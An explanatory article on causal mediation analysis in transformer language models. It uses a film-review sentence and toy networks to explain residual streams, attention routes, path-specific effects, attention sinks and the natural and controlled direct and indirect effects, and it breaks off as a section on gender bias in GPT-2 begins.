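# Causal mediation through token positions in neural networks, and why saliency maps do not show it

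## How a transformer moves information between token positions

Causal mediation analysis is a method for finding the intermediate steps through which a cause produces its effect. In work on language models, the cause is a change in the prompt, the effect is a change in the answer, and the steps are internal states of the network. A language model here means a neural network that takes in a text and gives a score to every candidate for the next word. Take this prompt:

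> The film was great from start to finish, and the reviews were

A model that has learned English should score "positive" above "negative" as the next word. This answer should depend chiefly on "great", since replacing it with "terrible" should reverse the answer. A separate question is how the information that the film was great reaches the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer. It may go straight from "great" to "were", or it may pass through a position in between, such as the comma. The comma carries no sentiment of its own, but it could still relay the information. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) uses short film reviews of this kind, with an adjective, then a comma, then a verb of liking or hating, to study where models keep such information.

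Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network whose design allows the position of a comma to carry information about an opinion expressed in the text.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word and the space before it usually form one token, as does a comma, while rarer strings split into several. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is often a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. If every word in the film sentence is one token, the prompt has thirteen token positions, with "great" at position 4, the comma at position 9 and "were" at position 13.

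For each token the model looks up a vector, that is, a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. Many models add a second vector that encodes the position. The result then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen of them. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It computes an update and adds it on. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the rule as

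$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $h_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding, and $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of the layer's two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The running sum at one position is the residual stream of that position. Every layer reads from it and adds to it.

Elhage and colleagues compare the residual stream to a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer writes there stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. The vector at each position has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so it has room for more than the identity of its own token. They avoid calling it an "embedding" partly because they believe some of its dimensions often hold information about other tokens. The vector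 above the comma therefore starts as a description of a comma but may later contain a good deal of information about the film.

After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The next-word prediction uses no other position's final state, so information about "great" can affect the answer only if it reaches position 13 by the end of the last layer.

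### Attention

Attention is the part of a layer that brings information from one position to another. An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. At each position $t$ a head computes a query vector, and at each position $i$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key vector and a value vector. The match between query and key sets how strongly $t$ draws on $i$; the value is what $t$ receives. More exactly, the head takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales it, and passes the results through a softmax to get weights $a_{ti}$ that are positive and sum to one. Its output at $t$ is

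$$o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i,$$

with $v_i$ the value vector at position $i$ and $W_O$ a matrix that the model has learned. The layer adds this output to the residual stream at $t$.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives an example with three positions, in which the last position puts attention weights of 30.9, 44.0 and 25.1 per cent on positions 1, 2 and 3. Suppose, for simplicity, that the values at these positions are the single numbers 2, 0 and −1. The weighted sum is then 0.309 × 2 + 0.440 × 0 − 0.251 × 1, or about 0.37. Position 2 has the largest weight but contributes nothing, because its value is zero. A position's contribution therefore depends on its value as well as its attention weight.

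By contrast, the MLP and the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors act on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) formalised this familiar observation in *Sightline*. Their computer-checked proof shows that if no chain of attention steps leads from one position to another, a tiny change at the first has no effect on the second. The theorem does not cover some recent hybrid models, which replace part of their attention layers with state-space layers that also carry information along the sequence.

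The condition $i \le t$ in the formula is the causal mask, which lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. In the film sentence, replacing "great" with "terrible" therefore cannot change the hidden states at "The film was" in any layer. The comma comes after the replaced word, so its hidden states can change. Since the comma's embedding is the same in both versions of the sentence, any difference in its hidden states must have arrived through attention.

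Some models narrow the mask further. In a sliding-window layer, each position reads only from a fixed number of recent positions. With a window of five tokens (the position itself and the four before it), information from "great" needs at least three attention steps to reach "were", nine places later, so the architecture forces the model to relay it through positions in between. With full attention, "were" can read "great" directly, and whether the model uses a relay has to be measured.

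### The transformer as a causal graph

The hidden states and the direct dependences between them form a directed graph with no cycles. The graph can be drawn as a grid with a column for each token position, a row for the embeddings, and a row for each layer. Each cell contains a hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$, which is a node. An edge runs from $h_j^{(l-1)}$ to $h_i^{(l)}$ whenever $j \le i$, because the layer computes $h_i^{(l)}$ from those states. The thirteen-token prompt in a twelve-layer model gives 169 nodes and 1,092 edges.

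Meng and colleagues treat this grid as a causal graph in the statistical sense. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats the computation that turns input into output in any neural network as a complete causal graph, in which every node between the two is a possible mediator. The program code fixes this graph, whereas researchers in human health or economics have to guess at theirs.

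Nodes can also be defined without token positions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses one node for each attention head and each MLP, which gives between 234 and 1,188 nodes, depending on the model. That graph suits questions about which component performs a given function, but it has no separate node for the comma, so questions about token positions need nodes with a position index.

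How many routes lead from an early word to the answer? Take three positions and two layers, and start at the embedding of position 1. The route must end at position 3 after layer 2, so the only freedom is where it stands after layer 1:

| After layer 1 | Route | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| position 1 | 1 → 1 → 3 | the information waits, then moves in layer 2 |
| position 2 | 1 → 2 → 3 | it moves to the middle, then on to the end |
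| position 3 | 1 → 3 → 3 | it moves in layer 1, then waits |

Through two layers, position 1 has three routes to position 3, position 2 has two, and position 3 has one. In general, the number of routes from position $i$ to position $n$ through $L$ layers is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n-i+L-1}{L-1}$. There are 10 routes from "great" to "were" in a two-layer model, 167,960 in a twelve-layer model and about 28 million in a twenty-four-layer model.

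Even these figures are low, because each arrow can represent several mechanisms. Information can move from one position to another through any of the layer's heads. It can stay at the same position through the residual connection or through any head that attends to its own position. With twelve heads per layer, the three routes in the table become 456. Counting whether each route passes through or around each layer's MLP raises the total to 1,824.

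Counting the routes does not show which of them carry information. In the twelve-layer model, 92,378 of the routes from "great" to "were", more than half, pass through the comma's column at some layer, and exactly as many pass through the column of each other token in between. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) proposed weighting each route by the product of the attention weights along it and summing these products.

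Suppose each position in the three-position model spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can see, which *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) assumes for a network before training. The three routes from position 1 then carry weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/9, for a total of 11/18, compared with 5/18 for position 2 and 2/18 for position 3. Early tokens have larger shares because more routes start from them. These totals leave out the residual connection. If half of each vector comes through the residual connection and half through attention, the shares for positions 1, 2 and 3 become 23/72, 17/72 and 32/72, so the last position has the largest share and the middle position the smallest.

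Chowdhury measured this U-shape in an untrained 24-layer network. After training, the broad shape remained but had sharp local peaks. In a test on several concatenated documents, the peaks lined up with the boundaries between documents. Training thus adds routes that depend on content and structure, which no formula based on position alone can predict. To learn which routes the information about "great" takes in a given model, one has to change something inside that model.

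### Prompt pairs, interventions and gradients

The usual experiment starts from two prompts that differ only in the feature under study and lead to different answers. Here, the clean prompt is the film sentence, and the corrupted prompt replaces "great" with "terrible". Tigges and colleagues gave both prompts in each pair the same format and number of tokens, so that every position in one had a counterpart in the other. If "terrible" split into two tokens, the comma would move to position 10, and position 9 would no longer hold the comma in both prompts. Meng and colleagues used a cruder form of corruption, in which they kept the words but added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, with a spread three times that of the embeddings.

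Researchers usually compare the two runs using the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Suppose the clean prompt gives "positive" a logit of 14 and "negative" a logit of 11, while the corrupted prompt gives them 11.5 and 13.5. With "positive" as the right answer in both runs, the logit difference falls by 5, from 3 to −2. Anything that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged. The difference also equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so at 3, "positive" is about twenty times as likely as "negative".

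An intervention sets a node to a chosen value and lets the model compute everything downstream from there. Causal theory writes this as $\mathrm{do}(z = z_2)$, where $z$ is the node and $z_2$ is the imposed value. Observing the two runs may show that the comma's hidden state changes with the adjective, but later layers might not use that change. If the experimenter overwrites only that hidden state and the logit difference changes, something downstream depends on it. Mediation analysis uses interventions to measure how much of the change of 5 passes through a chosen node (the indirect effect) and how much bypasses it (the direct effect).

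The other tool is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one value changes slightly and the other inputs stay the same. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$, the gradient is 2, so raising $x$ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02. An embedding consists of many numbers, so the gradient of the logit difference with respect to it is a list of rates, one for each number. A saliency map condenses the list for each input token into one score. One can also take the gradient with respect to a hidden state in a later layer, such as the comma's state after layer 6.

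The chain rule computes a gradient by multiplying the rates of change along each route through the graph and adding up the products. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, used this to bound how sensitive the final state at the last position can be to a given input token. They made the simplifying assumption that attention weights do not vary with the input. Their bound is a constant times the sum, over all routes, of the product of the slightly adjusted attention weights along each route.

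A gradient describes how a function changes very close to one input. For example, the gradient of $x^2$ at $x = 1$ is 2, so extrapolating from it to $x = 3$ gives a rise of 4, but $x^2$ actually rises by 8. Swapping "great" for "terrible" also changes the embedding by a large amount, so the gradient at "great" may not accurately predict how the swap changes the logit difference.

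## Nodes that matter and paths that carry an effect

Suppose an experimenter sets the comma's hidden state in the film sentence to zero, and the model stops preferring "positive". This shows that the output depends on the comma's state, but not that the comma relays the opinion from "great" to the answer. To establish that, the experimenter would also need to show that swapping "great" for "terrible" changes the comma's state, and that some of the swap's effect on the answer travels through that state.

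A node can transmit the effect of changing the prompt only if the change alters the node's value and the output depends on that value. If the node has the same value under both prompts, it passes the same value to later layers in both runs, so it cannot explain a difference between the outputs. If no change to the node would affect the output, the change caused by the new prompt cannot either. Neither condition is enough alone, as three small networks show.

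### Three networks with the same total effect

Each network has a source word $x_1$, a comma $x_2$, a last token $x_3$, one hidden state $h$ at the comma and an output $y$, which can stand for the logit difference.

| Network | Hidden state at the comma | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | $h = 2x_1 + 0.1x_2$ | $y = 3h + x_1 + 0.5x_3$ |
| B | $h = 0.1x_2$ | $y = 3h + 7x_1 + 0.5x_3$ |
| C | $h = 0.1x_2 + 5$ | $y = 3h + 7x_1 + 0.5x_3$ |

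Hold $x_2$ and $x_3$ at 1 and change $x_1$ from 0 ("terrible") to 1 ("great").

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ before and after | 0.1, 2.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 5.1, 5.1 |
| $y$ before and after | 0.8, 7.8 | 0.8, 7.8 | 15.8, 22.8 |
| Total effect | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Part that travels through $h$ | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in $y$ if $h$ is zero, at $x_1 = 1$ | 6.3 | 0.3 | 15.3 |

The total effect and the gradient of $y$ with respect to $x_1$ are both 7 in all three networks. In A, the change raises $h$ by 2, and $h$ has a weight of 3 in $y$, so 6 of the 7 units pass through the comma. In B and C, the comma's state does not change, and all 7 units pass directly from $x_1$ to $y$.

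Setting $h$ to zero gives a misleading ranking because $h$ is not zero under either prompt. The drop is 15.3 units for C and only 6.3 for A, although the comma in C carries none of the effect. The drop of 15.3 measures the distance from 5.1 to zero, which $x_1$ does not influence.

A medical case has the same structure. Birth-control pills can cause thrombosis by producing a certain blood chemical. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* recounts the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's argument about women who have this chemical for some other reason. The chemical endangers them, but the pill does not cause thrombosis through it, because they would have had the chemical anyway.

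The opposite failure occurs when the prompt alters a node that no later computation uses. If we change A's output to $y = 7x_1 + 0.5x_3$ and keep its $h$, the comma's state records $x_1$ perfectly, yet overwriting that state does not change the output. This is a risk with probing, in which researchers train a classifier to predict some property of the text from a hidden state. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information, but Mueller and colleagues point out that probing studies often did not check by intervention whether the model used it.

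A node can meet both conditions and still carry no effect, because the output may not respond to the particular change that the prompt makes in the node. Hidden states are vectors, and the prompt may alter one part of the vector while later layers use another. Let $h$ consist of two numbers, $2x_1$ and 5, and let $y$ be three times the second number plus $7x_1$. The prompt alters $h$, and $y$ depends on $h$, but the effect through $h$ is zero. A threshold can also block the effect. If $h$ is a single number and later layers respond to it only above 3, a rise from 0.1 to 2.1 does not change the output.

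### Path-specific effects

To measure the effect that passes through a node, one has to cut certain influences while leaving the nodes in place. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrated this with a drug that causes headaches. Deactivating the path from the drug to headache eliminates only the headaches the drug causes, whereas setting every patient's headache to zero also eliminates those with other causes. Pearl used this idea to define the effect transmitted along any chosen set of paths, and Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments can determine it.

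The definition compares a new value $x$ of the cause with a baseline value $x^*$. Let $g$ be the set of edges that make up the chosen paths. Now build a modified model $M_g$ in which every node computes the same function as before but may receive different inputs:

- Along an edge in $g$, it receives the current value of the earlier node.
- Along any other edge, it receives the value which the earlier node had at baseline.

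The path-specific effect is the total effect of the change in the modified model:

$$\mathrm{SE}_g(x, x^*) = Y_x(M_g) - Y_{x^*}(M_g).$$

For the path $x_1 \to h \to y$ in network A, the direct edge from $x_1$ to $y$ lies outside $g$, so $y$ receives the baseline value $x_1 = 0$ along it, while $h$ receives $x_1 = 1$. The output is 3 × 2.1 + 0 + 0.5 = 6.8, compared with 0.8 at baseline, so the effect is 6. For the direct path, $h$ stays at its baseline value of 0.1 and $y$ receives $x_1 = 1$. The output is 1.8, so the effect is 1.

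Why define the effect by edges, when freezing a few nodes would be simpler? Pearl answers with a graph in which two intermediate nodes lie on one path and each also lies on another. Suppose "great" ($x$) influences the comma ($z$) and the later word "reviews" ($w$), with $z = 2x$, $w = z + 3x$ and $y = w + 4z$. Changing $x$ from 0 to 1 raises $y$ by 13, along three paths:

| Path | Effect |
|---|---|
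| $x \to z \to w \to y$ | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 |
| $x \to w \to y$ | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| $x \to z \to y$ | 2 × 4 = 8 |

We can isolate the path through both nodes by using the baseline value of $x$ when computing $w$ and the baseline value of $z$ when computing $y$. Then $z$, $w$ and $y$ all equal 2, as the table shows. Freezing either node would block the path, because both have to change to carry the effect. In a linear network, the effect of each path is the product of the coefficients along it, and the effects of all the paths sum to the total. Path patching uses the same kind of intervention in transformers.

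In this calculation the comma has two values at once, since $w$ receives $z = 2$ while $y$ receives $z = 0$. Avin and colleagues call such a node a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. They show that, in general, experiments on patients cannot determine the effect when there is such a node. In one of their examples, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and by leading to treatment with antibiotics. To find the effect of AZT with antibiotic use held at what it would have been without AZT, one needs to know what each patient's pneumonia status would be both with and without the drug. No one can observe both in the same patient, but an experimenter can run a language model on both prompts and store every hidden state.

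This matters because transformers contain many recanting witnesses. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) note in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the residual stream carries information around every component, so every mediator has a bypass. They also prove that a mediator and its bypass do not interact when the downstream computation is affine (linear plus a constant). This condition holds for A, B and C, so the split into 6 and 1, or 0 and 7, is unambiguous.

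### Relays in series

In the example with three paths, the comma carries 8 + 2 = 10 units and "reviews" carries 3 + 2 = 5. These add up to 15, more than the total of 13, because the path through both nodes is counted twice.

The overlap is largest when one relay feeds another and there is no other route. Let $h_1 = 2x_1$, $h_2 = h_1$ and $y = 3.5h_2$. The total effect is 7, and the effects through $h_1$ and $h_2$ are also 7 each, so the node scores sum to 200 per cent. Both scores are correct, because blocking either relay stops the whole effect, but they are not shares of a fixed quantity.

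Relays in series are common in transformers. In the earlier example of a five-token sliding window, if all the information from "great" goes through "finish" and "reviews", each of those positions carries 100 per cent of it. The residual stream also creates series within a single position. Suppose layer 3 writes the opinion into the comma's column and nothing reads it until layer 20. The comma's states after layers 3 to 19 are then 17 nodes in series, each with a score of 100 per cent, although the opinion moved into the comma only once and out of it only once.

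One can avoid the double counting by comparing only nodes that never share a path. Every path through the grid has exactly one node in each row, so in a linear network the scores of all positions after any one layer sum to the total effect. One can also intervene on several nodes together. Replacing both $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their baseline values lowers $y$ by 7, the same as replacing one. Vaidvanathan and colleagues give a general formula that sums the single-node scores and adds a correction for every group of two or more nodes, which here is −7.

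### Paths that cancel

Adding up scores can also hide an effect. The birth-control pill causes thrombosis through the blood chemical, but it also prevents pregnancy, another cause of thrombosis. If the two influences were equally strong, the pill would have no net effect on the risk, even though it acted along both paths.

Philosophers argued for years about whether this description makes sense. Ellery Eells denied that the pill could be relevant to thrombosis in two ways within one population. On Weinberger's account, Cartwright explained the dual influence by treating the net effect as an average over different groups of women. Weinberger disagrees with both, arguing that the two influences can be present in the same woman. He builds instead on Pearl's definition of the effect along a path, which is how much the outcome would change if the change in the cause were transmitted only along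 that path. Each path's effect has a definite value, whatever the net effect is.

A small change to network A gives the same result. The formula $h = 2x_1 + 0.1x_2$ stays the same, but the output becomes $y = 3h - 6x_1 + 0.5x_3$. The output is 0.8 whether $x_1$ is 0 or 1, because the path through the comma contributes 6 and the direct path contributes −6. The comma mediates as much as it did in A, but its share of the total effect is undefined because the total is zero. With $-5x_1$ in place of $-6x_1$, the total is 1 and the comma's share is 600 per cent. When paths oppose each other, it is therefore safer to report effects in logits than as percentages.

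Experiments on language models are likely to miss complete cancellation, because they usually start from prompts that lead to different answers, but they do find partial cancellation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on a task of choosing the right one of two names, replacing the outputs of attention heads with values from a corrupted prompt. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in a known circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit's outputs already corrupted, replacing those of the other 118 heads therefore raised the difference and cancelled part of the drop.

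The effects of two paths from the same node can also cancel. If one head reads the comma's state with a weight of +3 and another with a weight of −3, the comma's total score is zero, although each edge carries an effect. A node score of zero therefore means that the node has no net effect.

### The first token

In real language models, the first token of a prompt often behaves like the comma in Network C. In many models this token is a special marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that it receives almost 80 per cent of the attention in Llama 405B in a typical prompt. Researchers call a token that attracts attention in this way an attention sink. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that 94 per cent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B give the first position an attention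 weight above 0.3.

However, the first token cannot mediate the effect of "great", because the causal mask keeps that token's hidden states identical in the clean and corrupted runs. The effect through the first token is exactly zero whenever the changed word comes later.

The model may nevertheless depend on it heavily. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few numbers in the hidden states, often at the first token, are thousands of times larger than the typical value. LLaMA2-7B has at most four of them. Setting these to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.47 to infinity, and lowered its average accuracy on a set of tests from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting them to their average over other texts changed almost nothing. Similarly, in Network C, setting $h$ to zero has an effect of 15.3 and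 setting it to 5.1 has none. In both cases the node supplies a constant that the rest of the model relies on.

The content of the first tokens seems to matter little. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that models break down when they lose access to the first few tokens of a long text, and that replacing those tokens with four line breaks restores performance to a comparable level.

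The damage an intervention does depends on the model and the method. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the zeroing test on a wider range of models. Zeroing raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.26 to more than 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B and from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B-v0.3, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Yet when Peng and colleagues deleted the opening marker from the same Mistral model's prompts, its prediction loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. A claim that a node is important is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the experimenter put in the node's place.

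A node that carries none of an effect can still control its size. Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change affected the hidden states of other tokens much more when the researchers removed the opening marker, which is the first token. The softmax helps explain this because it makes each head's attention weights sum to 1. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8, all other tokens share the remaining 0.2. Without the first token, their weights become five times as large. The first token therefore weakens the paths between other tokens, even though it lies on no path from the changed word.

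This also rules out testing for mediation by removing a node and checking whether the effect of the prompt disappears. Let $h$ be a constant 7 and $y = h x_1$. The total effect of $x_1$ is 7, and setting $h$ to zero eliminates it. But $h$ is the same under both prompts, so it carries none of the effect. Statisticians call such a variable a moderator.

The causal mask gives no such guarantee for sinks that come after the changed word. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes sinks on uninformative image patches in models that process both images and text, and cites an analysis arguing that sinks encode global information. Commas can be sinks too, and Sun and colleagues found massive activations at punctuation marks in several models, including Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B. They suggest that a model can store constants there with little loss because punctuation has little meaning of its own.

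The comma in the film sentence could therefore both supply a constant and relay the opinion. Suppose its state consists of two numbers, $2x_1$ and 5, and the output is $x_1$ plus three times each number. If $x_1 = 1$, setting the whole state to zero lowers the output by 21, of which 15 comes from the constant and 6 from the opinion. Replacing the state with its value from the "terrible" run lowers the output by 6, because the constant is the same in both runs.

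## Total, direct and indirect effects

If an experimenter runs the model on the "great" sentence but replaces the comma's hidden state with its value from the "terrible" sentence, the output depends on both prompts. Causal mediation analysis uses such mixed outputs to define direct and indirect effects. James Robins and Sander Greenland introduced the approach to epidemiology in *Identifiability and Exchangeability for Direct and Indirect Effects* (1992), and Pearl extended it to causal graphs in 2001.

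### The mixed output

Let $a = 1$ stand for the clean prompt ("great") and $a = 0$ for the corrupted one ("terrible"). Let $M$ be the mediator, for instance the comma's hidden state after layer 6, and let $M(a)$ be its value under prompt $a$. Then

$$Y(a, M(a'))$$

is the output when the model runs on prompt $a$ while the experimenter holds the mediator at the value it takes under prompt $a'$. If $a$ and $a'$ are the same prompt, the intervention changes nothing, because the mediator would have had that value anyway. $Y(1, M(1))$ is therefore the ordinary clean output and $Y(0, M(0))$ the ordinary corrupted one.

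In the film example these two logit differences were 3 and −2. Suppose that the mixed runs give −1 and 0:

| | Comma from "great" | Comma from "terrible" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with "great" | 3 | −1 |
| Prompt with "terrible" | 0 | −2 |

The total effect is the difference between the two unmixed outputs, $Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0)) = 5$. An indirect effect compares two cells in the same row, where only the comma's state changes, and a direct effect compares two cells in the same column, where only the prompt changes.

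Adding and subtracting a mixed output splits the total effect into one effect of each kind:

$$Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0)) = \underbrace{Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))}_{\text{indirect: } 4} + \underbrace{Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))}_{\text{direct: } 1}.$$

The other mixed output, $Y(0, M(1))$, gives an indirect effect of 2 and a direct effect of 3. Both splits add up to 5, but they differ in how much of the effect passes through the comma. In a linear network, such as network A with its split into 6 and 1, the two splits would be the same.

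Pearl defines both of his effects relative to a baseline, which here is the "terrible" prompt. The natural direct effect is the effect of changing the prompt while keeping the mediator at its baseline value. The natural indirect effect is the effect of giving the mediator its new value while keeping the baseline prompt. In the table these are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, while the total effect is 5. The remaining 2 is the interaction effect, which appears only when the comma and its bypass change together. Pearl's theorem gives the total effect as the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of going back from "great" to "terrible", which here is 2 − (−3) = 5.

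The gap between the total effect and the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects can be as large as the total effect itself. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which helps the patient only when combined with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, this patient's natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the treatment works.

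Pearl's definitions match questions that people ask outside statistics. A US court, in a ruling he quotes, held that the question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". This is a question about a natural direct effect, with qualifications as the mediator. The natural indirect effect of sex on hiring is how much the hiring of men would change if they had the qualifications they would have had as women, while employers still treated them as men.

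### Fixing the mediator at one chosen value

The controlled direct effect holds the mediator at a single value $m$ under both prompts:

$$\mathrm{CDE}(m) = Y(1, m) - Y(0, m).$$

An experimenter could measure the controlled direct effect by setting the comma's state to its average over many texts and then comparing the two prompts. The effect may depend on the value chosen. In the earlier example $y = h x_1$, it is 7 when $h$ is fixed at 7 and zero when $h$ is fixed at zero. In Pearl's aspirin example, the treatment has no natural direct effect on the patient, because he takes no aspirin without treatment, but it has a controlled direct effect once someone fixes his aspirin intake above zero.

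For one pair of prompts, the natural direct effect is the controlled direct effect at $m = M(0)$. The two differ when the experiment covers many pairs, because the controlled effect sets the comma's state to the same vector in every sentence, while the natural effect uses the state from each sentence's own baseline run.

There is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the comma's state at any value blocks the route through the comma but leaves the route around it open. Isolating the indirect effect requires a mixed output, computed by holding the prompt constant and giving the mediator, the comma's state, the value it would have had under the other prompt.

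### What the effects are called

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) recounts that Robins and Greenland defined a "pure" direct effect and a "total" indirect effect, and that Pearl later renamed the pure direct effect "natural". The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele uses "pure" and "total" for both direct and indirect effects, according to *Causation, mediation and explanation*, a review of his book. With "terrible" as the baseline, the names correspond as follows.

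| Difference | Operation | Name | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))$ | noising | total indirect effect | 4 |
| $Y(0,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | denoising | pure indirect effect; Pearl's natural indirect effect | 2 |
| $Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | what remains after noising | pure direct effect; Pearl's natural direct effect | 1 |
| $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(1))$ | what remains after denoising | total direct effect | 3 |

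"Natural indirect effect" has a second meaning in epidemiology. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* uses it for the total indirect effect, which makes the natural effects add up to the total effect. *Sampling weighting strategies in causal mediation analysis* uses subscripts to distinguish the two meanings, and *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses the terms "pure natural" and "total natural" effects.

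Research on language models adds to the confusion because either prompt can serve as the baseline, whereas in a drug trial the baseline is almost always the absence of treatment. Pearl's formula gives the denoising value if the corrupted prompt is the baseline, and the noising value with its sign reversed if the clean prompt is. The sign convention also varies. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, the formula for the indirect effect subtracts the output after the intervention from the ordinary output, while the accompanying diagram does the reverse.

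It is therefore safer to name an estimate by the operation that produced it:

- **Noising estimate:** the fall in the output when the mediator in a clean run receives its corrupted value, $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))$.
- **Denoising estimate:** the rise in the output when the mediator in a corrupted run receives its clean value, $Y(0,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))$.

Both are positive when the mediator's clean value favours the clean answer.

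### Why medicine needs a cross-world assumption

As in the AZT example, no one can observe $Y(1, M(0))$ in a patient. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with pointing out that this would require testing the same patients twice, with and without treatment.

Randomised trials do not solve the problem. Suppose a drug gives every patient a headache, so everyone who receives it takes aspirin, while half of the patients would take aspirin without the drug. Nobody recovers without the drug. With it, half recover only if they take aspirin, and the other half only if they do not. A randomised trial cannot determine how many would recover if the manufacturer removed the headache, so that patients took aspirin only if they would have taken it without the drug.

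In a trial of a drug, 50 per cent of patients recover with it and none without it. In a second trial, which also randomises aspirin, 50 per cent of those who take the drug recover, with or without aspirin. Neither trial shows whether the people who take aspirin anyway are the ones who need it or the ones who must avoid it. If the drug left patients' aspirin use unchanged, everyone who took it would recover in the first case and nobody would in the second.

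The formula for the average mixed output contains the missing information:

$$E[Y(1,M(0))] = \sum_m E[Y(1,m) \mid M(0)=m]\, P(M(0)=m).$$

The untreated group provides the probabilities $P(M(0) = m)$. The other factor is the average result of the drug with aspirin dose $m$ among patients who would have taken that dose without the drug. No trial can pick out those patients in the treated group. Statisticians usually assume that the result does not depend on what a patient would have done untreated, possibly after allowing for measured characteristics such as age:

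$$Y(1,m) \perp M(0) \mid W.$$

This is cross-world independence, which relates an outcome in a world where the patient received the drug to a choice in a world where the patient did not. Assuming it in the example gives 50 per cent, which is wrong for both populations.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes a split between "skeptics" and "advocates" of the assumption. The main objection is that experiments can neither enforce nor falsify it. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls it "fundamentally metaphysical". The assumption follows from Pearl's standard causal model, in which the error terms of different variables are independent, but *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) notes that it does not follow from Robins's model. Richardson and Rotnitzky add that a randomised trial could not detect the kind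 of dependence that Robins's model allows and Pearl's rules out.

The assumption also fails if the treatment affects a third variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome, as *Detecting and Understanding the Difference between Natural Mediation Effects* (2024) explains. It can fail even without such a variable, and Andrews and Didelez (2020) give a practical example in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*.

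Some researchers settle for upper and lower bounds, which in the drug example would run from zero to 100 per cent. Others estimate an interventional effect instead, for which they assign each patient a mediator value drawn at random from the distribution in the other treatment group. This effect is 50 per cent in both populations, and researchers can estimate it from trials, but it does not measure what would happen if the headache disappeared.

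### Why a neural network does not

With a language model, the experimenter can insert the comma's stored state from the "terrible" run into the "great" run and measure $Y(1, M(0))$ directly. With fixed weights and no random sampling, the result is exact for that pair of prompts, and averaging over many pairs requires no assumption about how one counterfactual world relates to another.

Third variables do not prevent this either, although transformers contain many of them. For example, the state of "great" after layer 1 depends on the prompt and can influence both the comma and the final position. In the mixed run, the model computes that state from the "great" prompt, as the definition requires. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if it is clear how to carry out the intervention. For a language model,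 the program that inserts the stored state specifies the intervention completely.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought natural direct and indirect effects to the study of language models. They worked mainly with five versions of GPT-2, with 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters, and asked which components carry gender stereotypes about occupations.

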